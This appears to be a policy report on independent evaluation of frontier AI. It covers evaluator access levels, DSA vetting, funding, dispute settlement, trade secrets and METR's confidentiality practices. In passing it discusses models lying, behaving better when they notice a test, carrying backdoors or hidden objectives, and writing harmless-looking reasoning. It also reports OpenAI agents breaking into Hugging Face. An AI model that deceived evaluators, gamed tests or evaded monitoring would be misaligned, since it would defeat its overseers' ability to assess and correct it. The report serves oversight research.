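- Its training did not reward it for subverting the developer's controls.
- Strong tests suggest that it has no tendency to do so.
- It never tried to do so while the company was using it internally.
- The company would notice if the model reasoned about doing so.

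Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove claims of this kind. This would make the necessity test easier to apply, because each claim determines what evidence evaluators need. To check the claim about internal use, for example, they would need logs of that use but not the model's weights.

### Leaks and staff time

AI companies worry that evaluators working inside their offices could take proprietary information to rivals, according to Reuters. Charnock and colleagues add that evaluators who work for several developers might pass on know-how unintentionally. Activations and gradients (the signals that show how to adjust a model in training) can help someone reconstruct parts of a model, sometimes including its weights.

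Deeper access also takes up staff time. Someone has to set it up securely and supervise the evaluators, and the few employees who know how may be busy preparing the model for release. Longer evaluations can delay the release.

Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage both the risk of leaks and the burden on staff with methods from other industries, such as appointing one person to coordinate the evaluation. Evaluators can also take many measurements through an API while the weights stay on the company's servers. The risk of leaks is therefore a good reason to refuse an evaluator a copy of the weights, but a much weaker reason to refuse measurements on the company's own machines. Evaluators will still remember what they learn, so that part of the objection remains. Evaluations do burden staff, but companies add to the work by negotiating new terms each time.

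A company can limit evaluators' access by narrowing the question they study, as a pilot at OpenAI shows. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would assess the company's work from the inside. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review, at OpenAI's offices, of how well the company's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many AI safety researchers complained that the programme fell far short of the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

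Transluce may not need an employee's full access to review one set of tests, so narrower access could pass a necessity test. But how much access is necessary depends on the evaluator's question. Under the DSA, researchers choose their own question, as long as it concerns a systemic risk. In a voluntary pilot, the company has to agree to the question, so it can avoid giving uncomfortable access by agreeing only to questions that don't require it.

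### Access levels and assurance levels

Charnock and colleagues divide access into three parts: access to the model, information about it, and time. The information covers training data, the set-up in which the model will run, the company's own test results and its safety measures. A company can give a lot of one part and little of another. For example, it might share detailed documents but give an evaluator only three days to read them, which makes them of little use.

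They combine these parts into three access levels:

- **AL1** provides black-box access, including the helpful-only version and the model's written reasoning, with basic information and at least 20 working days. It may suit a minor update.
- **AL2** adds log-probabilities, fine-tuning and a detailed account of the company's test methods. It may suit a model that is significantly more capable than its predecessor.
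- **AL3** adds activations, gradients, a breakdown of the training data and full internal test reports, and allows more than 20 working days. It may suit a model whose release depends on the results.

Charnock and colleagues believe these levels match the three standards behind "appropriate" access in the EU's Code of Practice: best practice, the state of the art, and something more innovative. They think AL2 is clearly feasible for developers.

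But these levels partly reflect what companies have been willing to share. AL2 includes no more information about training data than AL1, because no leading developer appeared to have disclosed more. A necessity test would be based on what the evaluator needs to find out, so it could require material that no company has yet provided.

Whether one resource can replace another depends on what the evaluator is trying to find out. In the lie detection experiment, more transcripts could replace log-probabilities. Charnock and colleagues write that different aspects of access "do not appear to be substitutable", but their example is a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour, which an evaluator could miss even after querying the model for months. They also accept that log-probabilities can partly make up for a short evaluation.

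*Frontier AI Auditing* grades audits by how much confidence they justify. Its four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) range from a short test of one system to permanent inspection of a whole company. The cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Duration | Main access | What the audit could miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, some internal information | Gaps between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
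| AAL-2 | Months | Grey-box access, internal safety documents, staff interviews | Undisclosed training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years | White-box access to all models, training data, authority to examine anything | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, inspections at short notice | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

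The paper recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. When it appeared in January 2026, it described AAL-3 as very difficult and AAL-4 as infeasible.

The two scales are easy to confuse. AAL-1 includes logits, the raw scores from which a model's probabilities are calculated, but Charnock and colleagues don't include even log-probabilities until AL2. An agreement for "level 1 access" could therefore lead to a dispute. The AALs also depend on how much the auditor has to trust the company. At AAL-1, auditors accept most of what the company tells them without checking it, so a clean result means little if the company is lying.

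Even complete access to one model can't remove this uncertainty. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns of audits that are right about the system they examined but wrong about the company's overall risk. For example, an evaluator might have complete white-box access to the public chatbot and find it safe while employees use a more powerful internal model with fewer restrictions. Requesting access to every internal model would look excessive if the evaluator only had to determine whether the chatbot is safe, but it would be much easier to justify if the company claimed that all its AI systems were under control.

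### The least access for each question

The table lists the least access likely to be enough to answer each of nine common questions. A regulator could use it as a starting point and let evaluators or companies argue for more or less. Companies would have the strongest grounds to object where only expert judgement supports the listed level of access, but evaluators often can't produce better evidence without the access they are asking for.

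| Evaluation question | Least access likely to be enough | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Does a system treat two groups differently? | Outputs, with enough queries (often thousands) | Experiment on small classifiers |
| Is the company returning the model's real answers? | Raw scores and activations, including the first hidden layer | Experiment on small classifiers, where detection was still weak on average |
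| Does the model tell a familiar kind of lie? | Log-probabilities for a rough check, one hidden layer for a more reliable one | Experiment on four language models |
| Does the model lie in unfamiliar ways? | Unknown, as activations from many layers were not reliably enough | Experiment on four language models |
| Could the model help with a dangerous task? | Helpful-only version, written reasoning and at least 20 working days, plus fine-tuning for a much more capable model | Expert judgement |
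| Does the model behave better when it notices a test? | Ability to edit its reasoning, plus activations for awareness it doesn't write down | Experiment on o3 and Anthropic's own tests |
| Does the model have a hidden objective? | Probably more than queries; weights and training data together have worked | One auditing game |
| Does the company follow its own safety rules? | Internal records and staff interviews | Expert judgement |
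| Has the company concealed a model or training run? | Records of all its computing use, with continuous monitoring | Expert judgement |

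## Who vets evaluators and settles disputes

A company may agree that a study needs certain data but object to the people requesting it. Under the DSA, a coordinator decides who qualifies, using a fixed list of conditions. AI developers mostly choose their own evaluators and usually make the final decision on requests for more access.

### What the DSA requires of researchers

Vetted researchers must belong to a research organisation. The DSA takes its definition of the term from a 2019 EU copyright directive, and it covers universities, research institutes and other bodies whose main purpose is research. The body must also work on a non-profit basis, reinvest all its profits in research, or have a public interest mission that a member state recognises. Requiring affiliation gives the coordinator an institution to hold responsible if data leaks, and it keeps out firms that would use the data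 to build products. The definition also excludes bodies that give a controlling company preferential access to their results, so a platform's rival can't get round the rule by founding an institute.

Researchers must also be independent of commercial interests, so that nobody uses the law to spy on a competitor or to produce findings for a client. The European Commission's regulation applies this condition to each project separately and lets applicants meet it by signing a declaration. A professor who advises a shoe retailer could study TikTok's role in an election but should not ask Zalando for its sales data.

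The duty to disclose funding provides a check on the declaration, which is easy to sign. Applicants should name their funders and give the amount and duration of each contribution, including pending grants. The regulation doesn't rule out any particular funder.

The last two conditions protect users and the public. Researchers have to show they can keep the data safe, for instance with a letter from their university confirming that they can use its secure facilities. They also have to publish their results free of charge, which stops them from selling what they learn or keeping it for a sponsor.

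In 2023, CDT Europe, a digital rights group, warned that Article 40 would not necessarily stop a law enforcement agency from qualifying. The group asked the Commission to exclude such agencies and anyone working for them, but the final regulation does not exclude them. A police force would probably fail the affiliation test, but a university institute with close ties to the police might pass.

None of these conditions tests applicants' competence. This matters less for platform research, where other academics can criticise a weak study after it appears. A weak test of an AI model can do more harm, because a developer may release the model based on its results. Respondents to a survey cited in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury et al., 2026) rated technical expertise the most important condition for credible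 verification.

### Four evaluators against the DSA's conditions

The table applies the five conditions to four kinds of AI evaluator. Its answers are predictions based on the wording of the rules, because coordinators had not approved anyone by mid-September 2026.

| Condition | University group | METR | For-profit testing firm | Freelancer or journalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research organisation | Yes | Probably | No, unless it reinvests all profits in research or has a recognised public mission | No, without a host institution |
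| Commercial independence | Yes, unless a member works for the company or a rival | Probably, but free computing credits need explaining | Doubtful if it sells developers other services | Usually |
| Disclosed funding | Yes | Yes, once it adds amounts | Possible, though clients may object | Yes |
| Ability to protect data | Depends on the university | Probably | Probably | Weak without outside facilities |
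| Free publication | Yes | Yes | Conflicts with selling confidential reports | Yes, unless behind a paywall |

METR is a useful test case because it is neither a university nor a business. The DSA's preamble allows research organisations to include civil society groups that do scientific research for a public interest mission, which describes METR fairly well. METR is funded by donations and a small contract with the European AI Office. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, but it uses large amounts of free model credits from the companies it assesses. It uses these credits for research and engineering as well as evaluations, and would struggle to do the same work without them. A coordinator might still accept this arrangement, because credits can't pay anyone's salary, but it would have good reason to ask how much they are worth.

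METR could also offer evidence that it can protect data. Its *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. A coordinator would still want to check that staff follow the policy.

The for-profit firm would be excluded almost automatically. That is sensible for platform data, which an advertising or data business could exploit for years. It is harder to justify for AI testing, because other industries rely on commercial auditors and *Frontier AI Auditing* expects AI to need both for-profit and non-profit ones. A rule about conflicts of interest would be more precise than a rule about legal form. Scale AI's *First independent model evaluator for the USAISI* announced that the US government's AI Safety Institute had chosen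 Scale as an evaluator. Scale also sold training data to AI developers, and Meta later bought 49% of the company. A ban on for-profit evaluators would have stopped Scale from testing any models, whereas a conflict rule could have stopped it from testing its customers' models and, after the sale, those of Meta and Meta's rivals.

Kalkar and colleagues propose barring evaluators from selling the companies they evaluate advice on fixing problems, much as US law restricts the other services financial auditors may sell to their clients.

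Freelancers and journalists can still ask companies for public data under the DSA, but they can't become vetted researchers on their own. The regulation accepts "any other form of legal association" with a research organisation as well as employment, so a visiting fellowship might be enough. Refusing a lone investigator a copy of users' private records is reasonable, because no institution would supervise the work or pay for the damage after a leak. The case for exclusion is weaker if the data never leaves a secure workspace. CDT Europe suggested such workspaces for researchers whose institutions have little data protection capacity. Many freelancers who test AI don't need confidential material, only an ordinary account and a safe harbour against suspension.

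### Selection by the developer

In AI, the developer normally picks the evaluator and sets the terms in a contract. According to a report by the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, its member companies use third-party assessments "where appropriate" to confirm safety claims or add expertise. The members decide when an assessment is appropriate. "They kind of write their own rules," said Miles Brundage, who left OpenAI and now runs AVERI, a non-profit that promotes AI auditing, as The Decoder reported.

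Under this arrangement, a developer can match the evaluator to the job and start within days, and no official has to learn the company's secrets to approve the visit. But evaluators depend on being invited. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluation reports since 2023. Twelve were done in partnership with developers, all on models from OpenAI or Anthropic. The other three, done without company involvement, cover DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models whose weights anyone can download. The list isn't a complete record, because METR sometimes tests other released models on its own, but its access to closed models has clearly come mostly by invitation.

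Refusing payment doesn't remove this dependence. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their best internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR let any of them withdraw silently partway through. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies and left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant. METR stands by its conclusions but writes that the exercise "was not designed to provide robust accountability". Few evaluators are this candid, and one that also relied on the companies for income would have even more reason to be careful.

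### The AEF-1 standard

AEF-1, a 2025 standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum terms for third-party evaluations. As *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarises it, evaluators should at least be able to put any question to the model, and ideally see its internals. They need enough time, and enough computing power to explore and repeat tests. They should also control the scope, the methods and how they present the results, and be open about how they worked.

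Unlike the DSA's conditions, which mostly test the researcher, these mostly test what the developer provides. AEF-1 does set one firm rule for evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues report that evaluators must step aside if they or their immediate family directly hold shares in the company under evaluation. The rule wouldn't exclude an evaluator who hopes the company will hire them or invite them back. *Frontier AI Auditing* goes further and recommends cooling-off periods for people who move between companies and auditors in either direction.

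AEF-1 is most useful as a checklist that readers can compare with a published evaluation to see what was missing. Its authority is limited because evaluators wrote much of it, with contributions from METR's staff according to METR's *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025), and a developer that ignores it loses only some goodwill. Adan and colleagues add that the standard assumes an evaluator already has enough access to be worth assessing.

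### Who pays the evaluator

Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* points out that many evaluation groups are small, so losing a client is risky for them. Kalkar and colleagues compare the situation to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid agencies to rate their securities and could go to another agency if the first didn't give them the top rating. An AI developer that chooses and pays its evaluator can shop around in the same way, and laws that require audits don't prevent this if they let the developer choose.

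Donations avoid the problem but create others. AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted, according to The Decoder. Its donors include industry insiders, and METR would refuse money from any who worked for a frontier developer. Donors can also lose interest, and an evaluator that closes after two years can't check whether a company kept its promises.

Kalkar and colleagues would instead make companies pay compulsory fees into a common fund. A separate administrator would choose and pay the evaluator, and would keep a reserve to pay for repeat tests, which neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto. Drug companies have paid fees towards the US regulator's review of their products since 1992. Voluntary payments can leave an oversight body dependent on the company it oversees. Meta put $130 million into a trust for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals about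 deleted posts, but the board still relies on Meta to top up the trust.

The authors work for organisations in the evaluation field, which could gain from such a fund. But they are right on their main point, that a developer has much less influence over the result of an evaluation it pays for if it can't choose the evaluator. A fund would need legislation. Until then, developers could at least let someone else choose the evaluator from a list of acceptable ones.

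### A small circle of trusted evaluators

Companies prefer evaluators who have handled secrets before, and evaluators get that experience only if a company admits them. The few evaluators admitted early could therefore become the only candidates. Some names already recur. METR, Apollo Research and Transluce are three of the four groups that OpenAI admitted for its embedded pilot, and staff from all three helped write *Frontier AI Auditing*. Conrad Stosz of Transluce was also the lead author of AEF-1. Geoff Ralston, a former president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, has given money to both METR and AVERI.

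People who share employers, friends and funders may also share blind spots, though there is nothing improper in these ties and any young field is small. Kalkar and colleagues cite research warning of an ideological "monoculture" in which evaluators and developers have similar ideas about which risks matter. For example, an evaluator who thinks mainly about AI escaping human control may never ask whether a chatbot gives worse medical advice in Swahili.

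Adan and colleagues studied 12 African AI evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025, along with three joint tests by the international network of government AI safety institutes. African teams often supplied data, languages and test questions while institutions elsewhere controlled the computing power and the rules. Teams that designed an evaluation without controlling the resources to run it never achieved more than partial independence. In one joint test, Kenya's institute built new tasks on fraud and phishing, but the published record doesn't show it running any model. The sample is too small to establish how common this is, and it covers only publicly documented projects, but it shows that inviting more groups to take part won't necessarily create more groups able to evaluate a model alone.

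A regulator could reserve some places for newcomers and pair them with an experienced group that remains responsible for security. The regulator would also have to give the newcomers computing power, or they would end up annotating other people's tests.

### Deciding between company and evaluator

Suppose an evaluator has 20 working days to find out whether a new model lies to users. After a week, the evaluator asks for activations from one hidden layer, and the developer offers more transcripts instead. Goyal and colleagues found that extra transcripts were a good substitute for some models and a poor one for others. Whoever settles the dispute has to understand this, be independent of both sides and decide within a few days.

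#### A regulator

A regulator such as the DSA's coordinator can issue a binding order, and later applicants can learn what to expect from its published decisions. But the coordinator for OpenAI is a media regulator, which would need outside help to judge a request for activations. The experts it consults must not have ties to the applicant or the company, and in such a small field few people would qualify. The process would also be too slow, because the DSA's time limits for an objection and a decision add up to 30 days, and the test would be over before the regulator decided.

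Coordinators are legally independent authorities, which gives them some protection against political pressure. Capture by the companies is a more plausible worry in a country that hosts most of them, such as Ireland, because a small regulator repeatedly deals with the same large legal departments.

#### An independent advisory body

In its 2023 submission, CDT Europe asked the Commission to create an advisory body with its own legal personality and annual budget, partly to guard against corporate capture and government overreach. The body would help coordinators vet researchers and choose safeguards, and would check whether companies and researchers followed the rules. It could also help send randomly selected applications to a second country's coordinator to see whether both reached the same decision.

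The Commission settled for letting coordinators consult individual experts instead of creating a permanent advisory body. A permanent body would have built up expertise that one-off consultations don't, and it could have spared the Irish coordinator from working everything out alone. But it would only have advised, so in the dispute over activations, the regulator would have had to wait for the advice and then make its own decision. Such a body would help most if it published guidance in advance on which access each common type of test needs.

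#### A government AI institute

Government institutes probably have the most relevant expertise of any public body, because they test models themselves. In the example, an institute with access to the model could measure how much the evaluator would lose without the activations. The US standards agency NIST has begun an evaluation programme that uses blind datasets, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Experience with such tests would help an institute judge tests designed by others.

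The drawback is that governments have their own interests in AI. They buy it for their armed forces and want their national companies to succeed, so a minister might press an institute to be lenient with a domestic developer or harsh with a foreign one. Kalkar and colleagues suggest insulating the body that approves evaluators from political shifts and government salary caps, which make it hard to compete with AI companies for staff. They also think this body should not carry out evaluations itself.

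Britain's AI Security Institute helps to fund METR, and the European AI Office pays METR for technical assistance. A developer in a dispute with METR could fairly object that neither would be a neutral judge.

#### An accreditation body

Accreditation can prevent some disputes by establishing in advance that an evaluator is competent and secure. California's SB 813, passed in September 2026, lets organisations seek official status as independent AI verifiers by showing expertise, independence and documented methods, though developers do not have to hire one. Connecticut is running a pilot with up to five such organisations, and companies that pass can use the result as supporting evidence in civil lawsuits. Companies therefore have a reason to take part, but also to prefer a lenient verifier.

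Kalkar and colleagues propose accrediting evaluators only for specific kinds of work, so approval to assess AI tutors would not extend to testing models' hacking skills. They also recommend testing evaluators by secretly mixing simulated cases into their ordinary work, as some forensic laboratories do. Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies and civil society groups, wants overseeing bodies to keep public registers and publish the outcomes of disciplinary cases. These measures would give developers a better reason to trust an evaluator than recognizing its name, and would give new evaluators a way to earn that trust.

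An accreditation body funded by its members' fees may be reluctant to expel them. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore proposes an "auditor of auditors" with government-approved standards, modelled on the body that oversees US accounting firms. Established evaluators could also push for expensive requirements that keep out competitors. Accreditation also gives the body no power over developers, so it could confirm that a request for a model's activations was sound but could not make the company hand them over.

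#### The contract alone

A contract can be the quickest way to settle disputes, and it keeps the state out entirely. The parties could name a neutral expert before testing starts and agree to accept that person's decision within 48 hours. The parties know the model and the test better than any regulator would.

But a developer has to agree to such a clause, and an evaluator that hopes to be invited back will hesitate to use it. Nobody else can enforce the contract, although the public depends on the evaluation's results. Contracts work best for practical matters such as working hours and equipment, where both sides want the evaluation to go smoothly.

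#### Combining them

Kalkar and colleagues propose that an oversight body approve evaluators and check that their requests are proportionate, while a separate arbitration authority makes final, legally binding decisions on access. As under the DSA, a company that objected would have to propose an alternative. With the two tasks separated, neither body would have to review its own decisions, which a DSA coordinator must do when a company asks it to amend a reasoned request. The plan also needs a fund administrator, a standards body, certifiers for individual evaluators and institutions to validate test methods, most of which don't yet exist for AI.

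A smaller version could start sooner. Accreditation would determine who may evaluate. A technical arbitrator chosen in advance would settle urgent disputes about access, and a regulator could fine companies that ignored the arbitrator's decisions. Disputes about months-long studies of usage data wouldn't need the arbitrator, since a coordinator would have time to settle them. The arbitrator's decisions would also have to bind whoever holds the evidence. Kalkar and colleagues describe how Michigan's state auditor failed to get complete and timely data about an unemployment benefits system because the agency running it depended on an outside developer.

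Even a fast arbitrator may rule too late, and a developer can gain from delay if the evaluator has to report on whatever it has seen by then. Kalkar and colleagues suggest making "insufficient evidence" a valid result, with the report stating what the evaluator could not assess and why. A developer that withheld its model's activations could then not get a passing result on whether the model lies. The evaluator would have to be free to publish this result, but no new institution would be needed.

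## Protecting trade secrets during access and publication

After a company accepts an evaluator, the two sides must agree on what the evaluator may see and how much of it the public may read. Companies usually invoke trade secrets on both points. The legal definition of a trade secret is narrower than the everyday one, and some of what AI companies withhold probably falls outside it.

### The three-part test

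The EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 sets three conditions for information to count as a trade secret. It must not be generally known or easily accessible to people who normally work with that kind of information. It must have commercial value because it is secret, and whoever controls it must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. US federal law sets much the same conditions. The table applies them to five kinds of material that evaluators ask for.

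| Material | Secret? | Valuable because secret? | Reasonable steps? | Trade secret? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of a closed model | Yes | Yes, since a rival could run the model | Usually | Yes |
| Training data | The selection and filtering, rarely the single web page | Yes | Usually | In part |
| System prompt | Doubtful if users can extract it | Usually not much | Varies | Often not |
| Raw reasoning text | Yes, if users see only a summary | In bulk, yes | Usually | Depends on the passage and the amount |
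| Safety incident logs | Yes | Disputed | Usually | Depends on the entry |

Model weights are the easiest to claim as a trade secret, although a developer that lets anyone download them, as DeepSeek does, gives up the claim. Training data is harder to claim because much of it comes from public websites. But the EU Trade Secrets Directive also covers how known pieces are assembled, so a developer's selection of a billion public pages can be secret. The AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training content, and they can't claim secrecy for anything in that summary.

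A system prompt is the set of standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message. Users often coax chatbots into repeating theirs, and Anthropic publishes the prompts for its Claude apps. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) notes that OpenAI's own report on how its agents broke into Hugging Face omits the system prompt OpenAI gave them. The test the agents were taking comes with standard prompt templates, so OpenAI could have had a secret to protect only if it wrote its own version. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's question about the omission.

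Developers often hide a model's raw reasoning and show users a summary. One commercial reason is that a rival could train its own model on large amounts of the raw text. Goyal and colleagues point out that outsiders can copy a frontier model's abilities even through ordinary API access. But the commercial concern depends on how much text is disclosed, and a single line in which an agent expresses excitement would be useless to a rival.

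Incident logs are the hardest case. They can have competitive value, since a rival that reads about a failed experiment can avoid repeating it, but much of their content may simply be embarrassing. Under the directive's preamble, information is valuable if its disclosure would harm the holder's business or financial interests, and a company could argue that damage to its reputation causes such harm. On that reading, almost any scandal would be a trade secret, which is hard to reconcile with the directive's exception for people who reveal wrongdoing to protect the public interest. Logs may also contain other companies' secrets. The investigators at OpenAI left some search terms out of their report because the terms named outside services that nobody had yet publicly linked to the incident.

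Some information is secret only for a limited time. METR puts release dates in its most sensitive category of company information, alongside training processes and internal incidents, but a release date stops being secret on the day of the release. Evaluators could ask for an end date on such redactions, so that the redacted text is published later without a new negotiation.

Even a genuine trade secret doesn't entitle a company to refuse access. The directive forbids people to acquire, use or disclose secrets unlawfully, but leaves in place other laws that require companies to disclose them. It does give companies a good reason to insist on non-disclosure agreements (NDAs). A developer that showed outsiders its training methods without one might later struggle to persuade a court that it had taken reasonable steps to keep them secret.

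### Objecting under Article 40(5)

The DSA is one of the laws that can require disclosure. According to the text of Article 40 in Prighter's *Data access and scrutiny*, a company can seek to amend a reasoned request only if it lacks the data or if access "will lead to significant vulnerabilities" in its security or in the protection of confidential information. The article names trade secrets as the main example. The company therefore has to show that giving the data to these researchers on these terms would put a trade secret at serious risk, not just that the data contains one.

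The European Commission's regulation gives the coordinator three things to weigh:

- whether the company has substantiated the vulnerability and its significance
- how likely the harm is, and how severe it would be
- how far the access conditions in the reasoned request already reduce the risk

Suppose a video platform objects to sharing a dated record of changes to its ranking system because a competitor could use it to copy the system. The objection would be reasonable if the coordinator planned to let researchers download the record to a university server. If researchers could only read it in a secure processing environment, a leak would be just as harmful but much less likely, and the company would have to explain how the secret might still get out.

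Recital 21 of the regulation's preamble applies the same reasoning to all commercial objections, which may justify stricter security but are not "a ground to automatically refuse access". The word "automatically" means that a coordinator could still accept a refusal after examining the case, and a recital isn't binding by itself. But Article 40 has much the same effect, because a company must propose an alternative that is "appropriate and sufficient" for the purpose, and a request that offers no alternative is invalid.

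By that stage the coordinator should already have considered trade secrets once, because it must take them into account when it sets the access conditions, along with the conditions the company has suggested in its data catalogue. A company with a serious concern about a dataset would therefore do well to explain it in the catalogue before anyone applies.

The conditions can include an NDA between the lead researcher and the company. It is less clear whether a company can demand a further NDA once the coordinator has issued the reasoned request. The regulation bars companies from adding their own conditions on personal data, deletion or software, but it has no such ban on extra confidentiality clauses. Still, the coordinator is supposed to determine the legal terms of access, so a company that withheld data until researchers signed its own contract would have a weak case.

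The rule on supporting documents is looser. If sharing a codebook or a description of the system's architecture would create a significant vulnerability, the company only has to notify the coordinator and, "where possible", propose other information. The regulation sets no deadline or test for this. A company could deliver a dataset on time but withhold the document that explains many of its columns.

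Article 40 gives companies no right to read a study before it appears. Researchers must publish their results, subject to the rights and interests of "the recipients of the service", meaning its users, but the clause does not mention the company's interests. The company's secrets are protected at publication only as far as the confidentiality terms the researchers accepted at the start. A platform could propose a clause letting it check drafts for secrets, and a coordinator might well agree if the check had a short deadline. A right to approve conclusions would be much harder to reconcile with independent research.

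The amendment procedure applies only to requests on behalf of researchers. Coordinators and the Commission can separately require a company to explain the design, logic and testing of its algorithms. They must take due account of trade secrets when they use what they learn.

### Confidentiality in Europe, redaction in California

The EU's AI Act also lets officials see trade secrets on the condition that they keep them confidential. Article 78 requires the Commission and everyone who helps it apply the Act, including outside experts, to protect trade secrets and source code. They may request only what they strictly need, must store it securely, and must delete it when they no longer need it. The Commission can therefore see a great deal of information, very little of which becomes public. The Code of Practice calls for developers to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports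 where this helps to assess or reduce systemic risk, but they may remove sensitive commercial information.

California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish its documents but allows redactions where necessary to protect trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as it can without revealing the content, and keep the unredacted text for five years. New York and Illinois built their laws on the same template, so a developer covered by all three will probably prepare a single redacted version.

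In California, readers at least learn that a passage is missing and roughly why. But the company chooses its own redactions, and no official routinely compares the redacted and full versions. The five-year rule matters mainly if the attorney general later has a reason to ask for the full text. An Illinois auditor would be well placed to compare the versions every year from 2028, but only if the audit included checking redactions.

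California also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, which exempts the reports from public records requests. The Hugging Face break-in didn't trigger even this duty. Goyal and colleagues explain that the law defines such incidents narrowly, around death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. The public therefore knows about the break-in mostly from voluntary reports, made on terms the parties negotiated themselves.

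### Signing the agreement

These negotiations usually start with an NDA, and many NDAs cover more than trade secrets. In November 2025, METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max under what it called a standard NDA, which required OpenAI's communications and legal staff to review and approve METR's post. METR (2026) accepted the same condition for GPT-5.6 Sol the following June. Lawyers can judge whether a sentence reveals a trade secret, but communications staff usually focus on the company's image, so the need for secrecy alone makes it hard to justify requiring their approval. METR disclosed the condition at the top of both posts, so readers know about the review but can't see any text it removed.

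The cuts to METR's August 2025 report on GPT-5 may have been modest. Lucas Sato of METR wrote that the report left out details of a checklist OpenAI had completed, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. Sato wrote that these omissions didn't affect METR's conclusions or tone, and thought OpenAI's review was reasonable for a report that METR didn't intend as formal oversight.

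Anthropic used its right of review more narrowly in 2025, when METR assessed a report on whether its Claude Opus 4 model might sabotage the company's work. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the two sides understood that Anthropic would check for leaks but that conclusions about risk did not need its approval. Anthropic made no changes. But this understanding was informal, and a new legal team could have read the NDA differently. A contract that lists the kinds of information the company may remove and bars any other changes would protect evaluators better.

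The same review shows a benefit of confidentiality. METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, for example that it had not trained the model to hide a dangerous capability. Anthropic first replied that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. (Such pressure can teach a model to write reasoning that looks harmless.) When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. A company answering in public would probably have given the most guarded reply its lawyers could write and not looked further.

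METR could not publish Anthropic's answers, but it did publish the questions. Publishing the questions takes little effort and makes confidential work easier to check, because other experts can at least see what the evaluator did not ask.

### Keeping the secret inside METR

METR labels documents and chat channels with one of its six confidentiality levels, so staff don't have to remember which level applies. Unreleased models have animal codenames such as "playful-panda", and METR expects staff to say "the playful-panda lab" even if they know the developer's name. Only people working on the evaluation can see the model's replies, and they use a separate, secret copy of METR's analysis code.

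Most of the policy deals with careless talk. New staff practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews. The policy warns them about meeting titles shown on screens outside conference rooms and about betting on prediction markets when they have inside knowledge. They also shouldn't confirm that METR does *not* have access to a model, since a few such denials would reveal which model it can access.

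The policy also restricts what METR's staff can tell the public. They may compare two models on specific published results, but they should avoid sweeping claims outside official statements, such as saying that no laboratory is close to a certain capability. The policy may therefore prevent an expert from correcting a reassuring public belief that they know is false.

Secrecy also makes the analysis worse, because when an evaluator limits a secret to two or three people, fewer colleagues can notice their mistakes. METR's Ajeya Cotra describes this problem in Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice*. For months, only a tiny group at METR could discuss the information behind its *Frontier Risk Report*. When the group could finally talk to more colleagues, those discussions raised considerations it had missed. In a separate exercise that tested a company's defences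 from the inside, one employee worked alone for three weeks and hid the work from a manager in regular meetings.

These precautions do not always work. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from that spring. In March, attackers stole a key to public models and, over three weeks, used about $600,000 in credits that a developer had given METR. In May, attackers probed METR's public systems while one of those systems had a flaw that could have exposed unpublished results. The database behind it should have held nothing sensitive, but someone had accidentally included data from sensitive models. An independent security researcher found and reported the flaw. METR believes the attackers never discovered it and obtained no sensitive information in either incident.

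A developer can fairly cite the May incident when it asks for stricter handling, because a confidentiality level doesn't protect data stored in the wrong database. METR has since hired a security lead and separated its public systems from its internal ones. The incident is a weaker argument for refusing access altogether, since METR could have tested models on the developer's own systems.

### Two sets of terms in 2026

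METR worked under two different arrangements in 2026. For the *Frontier Risk Report*, it assessed the risk that AI agents inside four companies would start operating without permission. For the Hugging Face inquiry, two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated a single incident at OpenAI.

| Term | *Frontier Risk Report* | Inquiry at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
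| Companies | Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Access | Best internal models with raw reasoning, and written answers to METR's questions | Six days on site, agents' messages and transcripts, talks with nine researchers |
| Questions | METR's, each with an obvious link to the risk | Seven agreed in advance, including one that OpenAI added |
| What the company could redact | Any non-public information about itself | Any non-public information except the broad scope and terms of the work |
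| Company approval of the report | Not required | No separate approval described, but OpenAI could redact the text itself |
| Leaving early | Possible without any public notice | No term disclosed |
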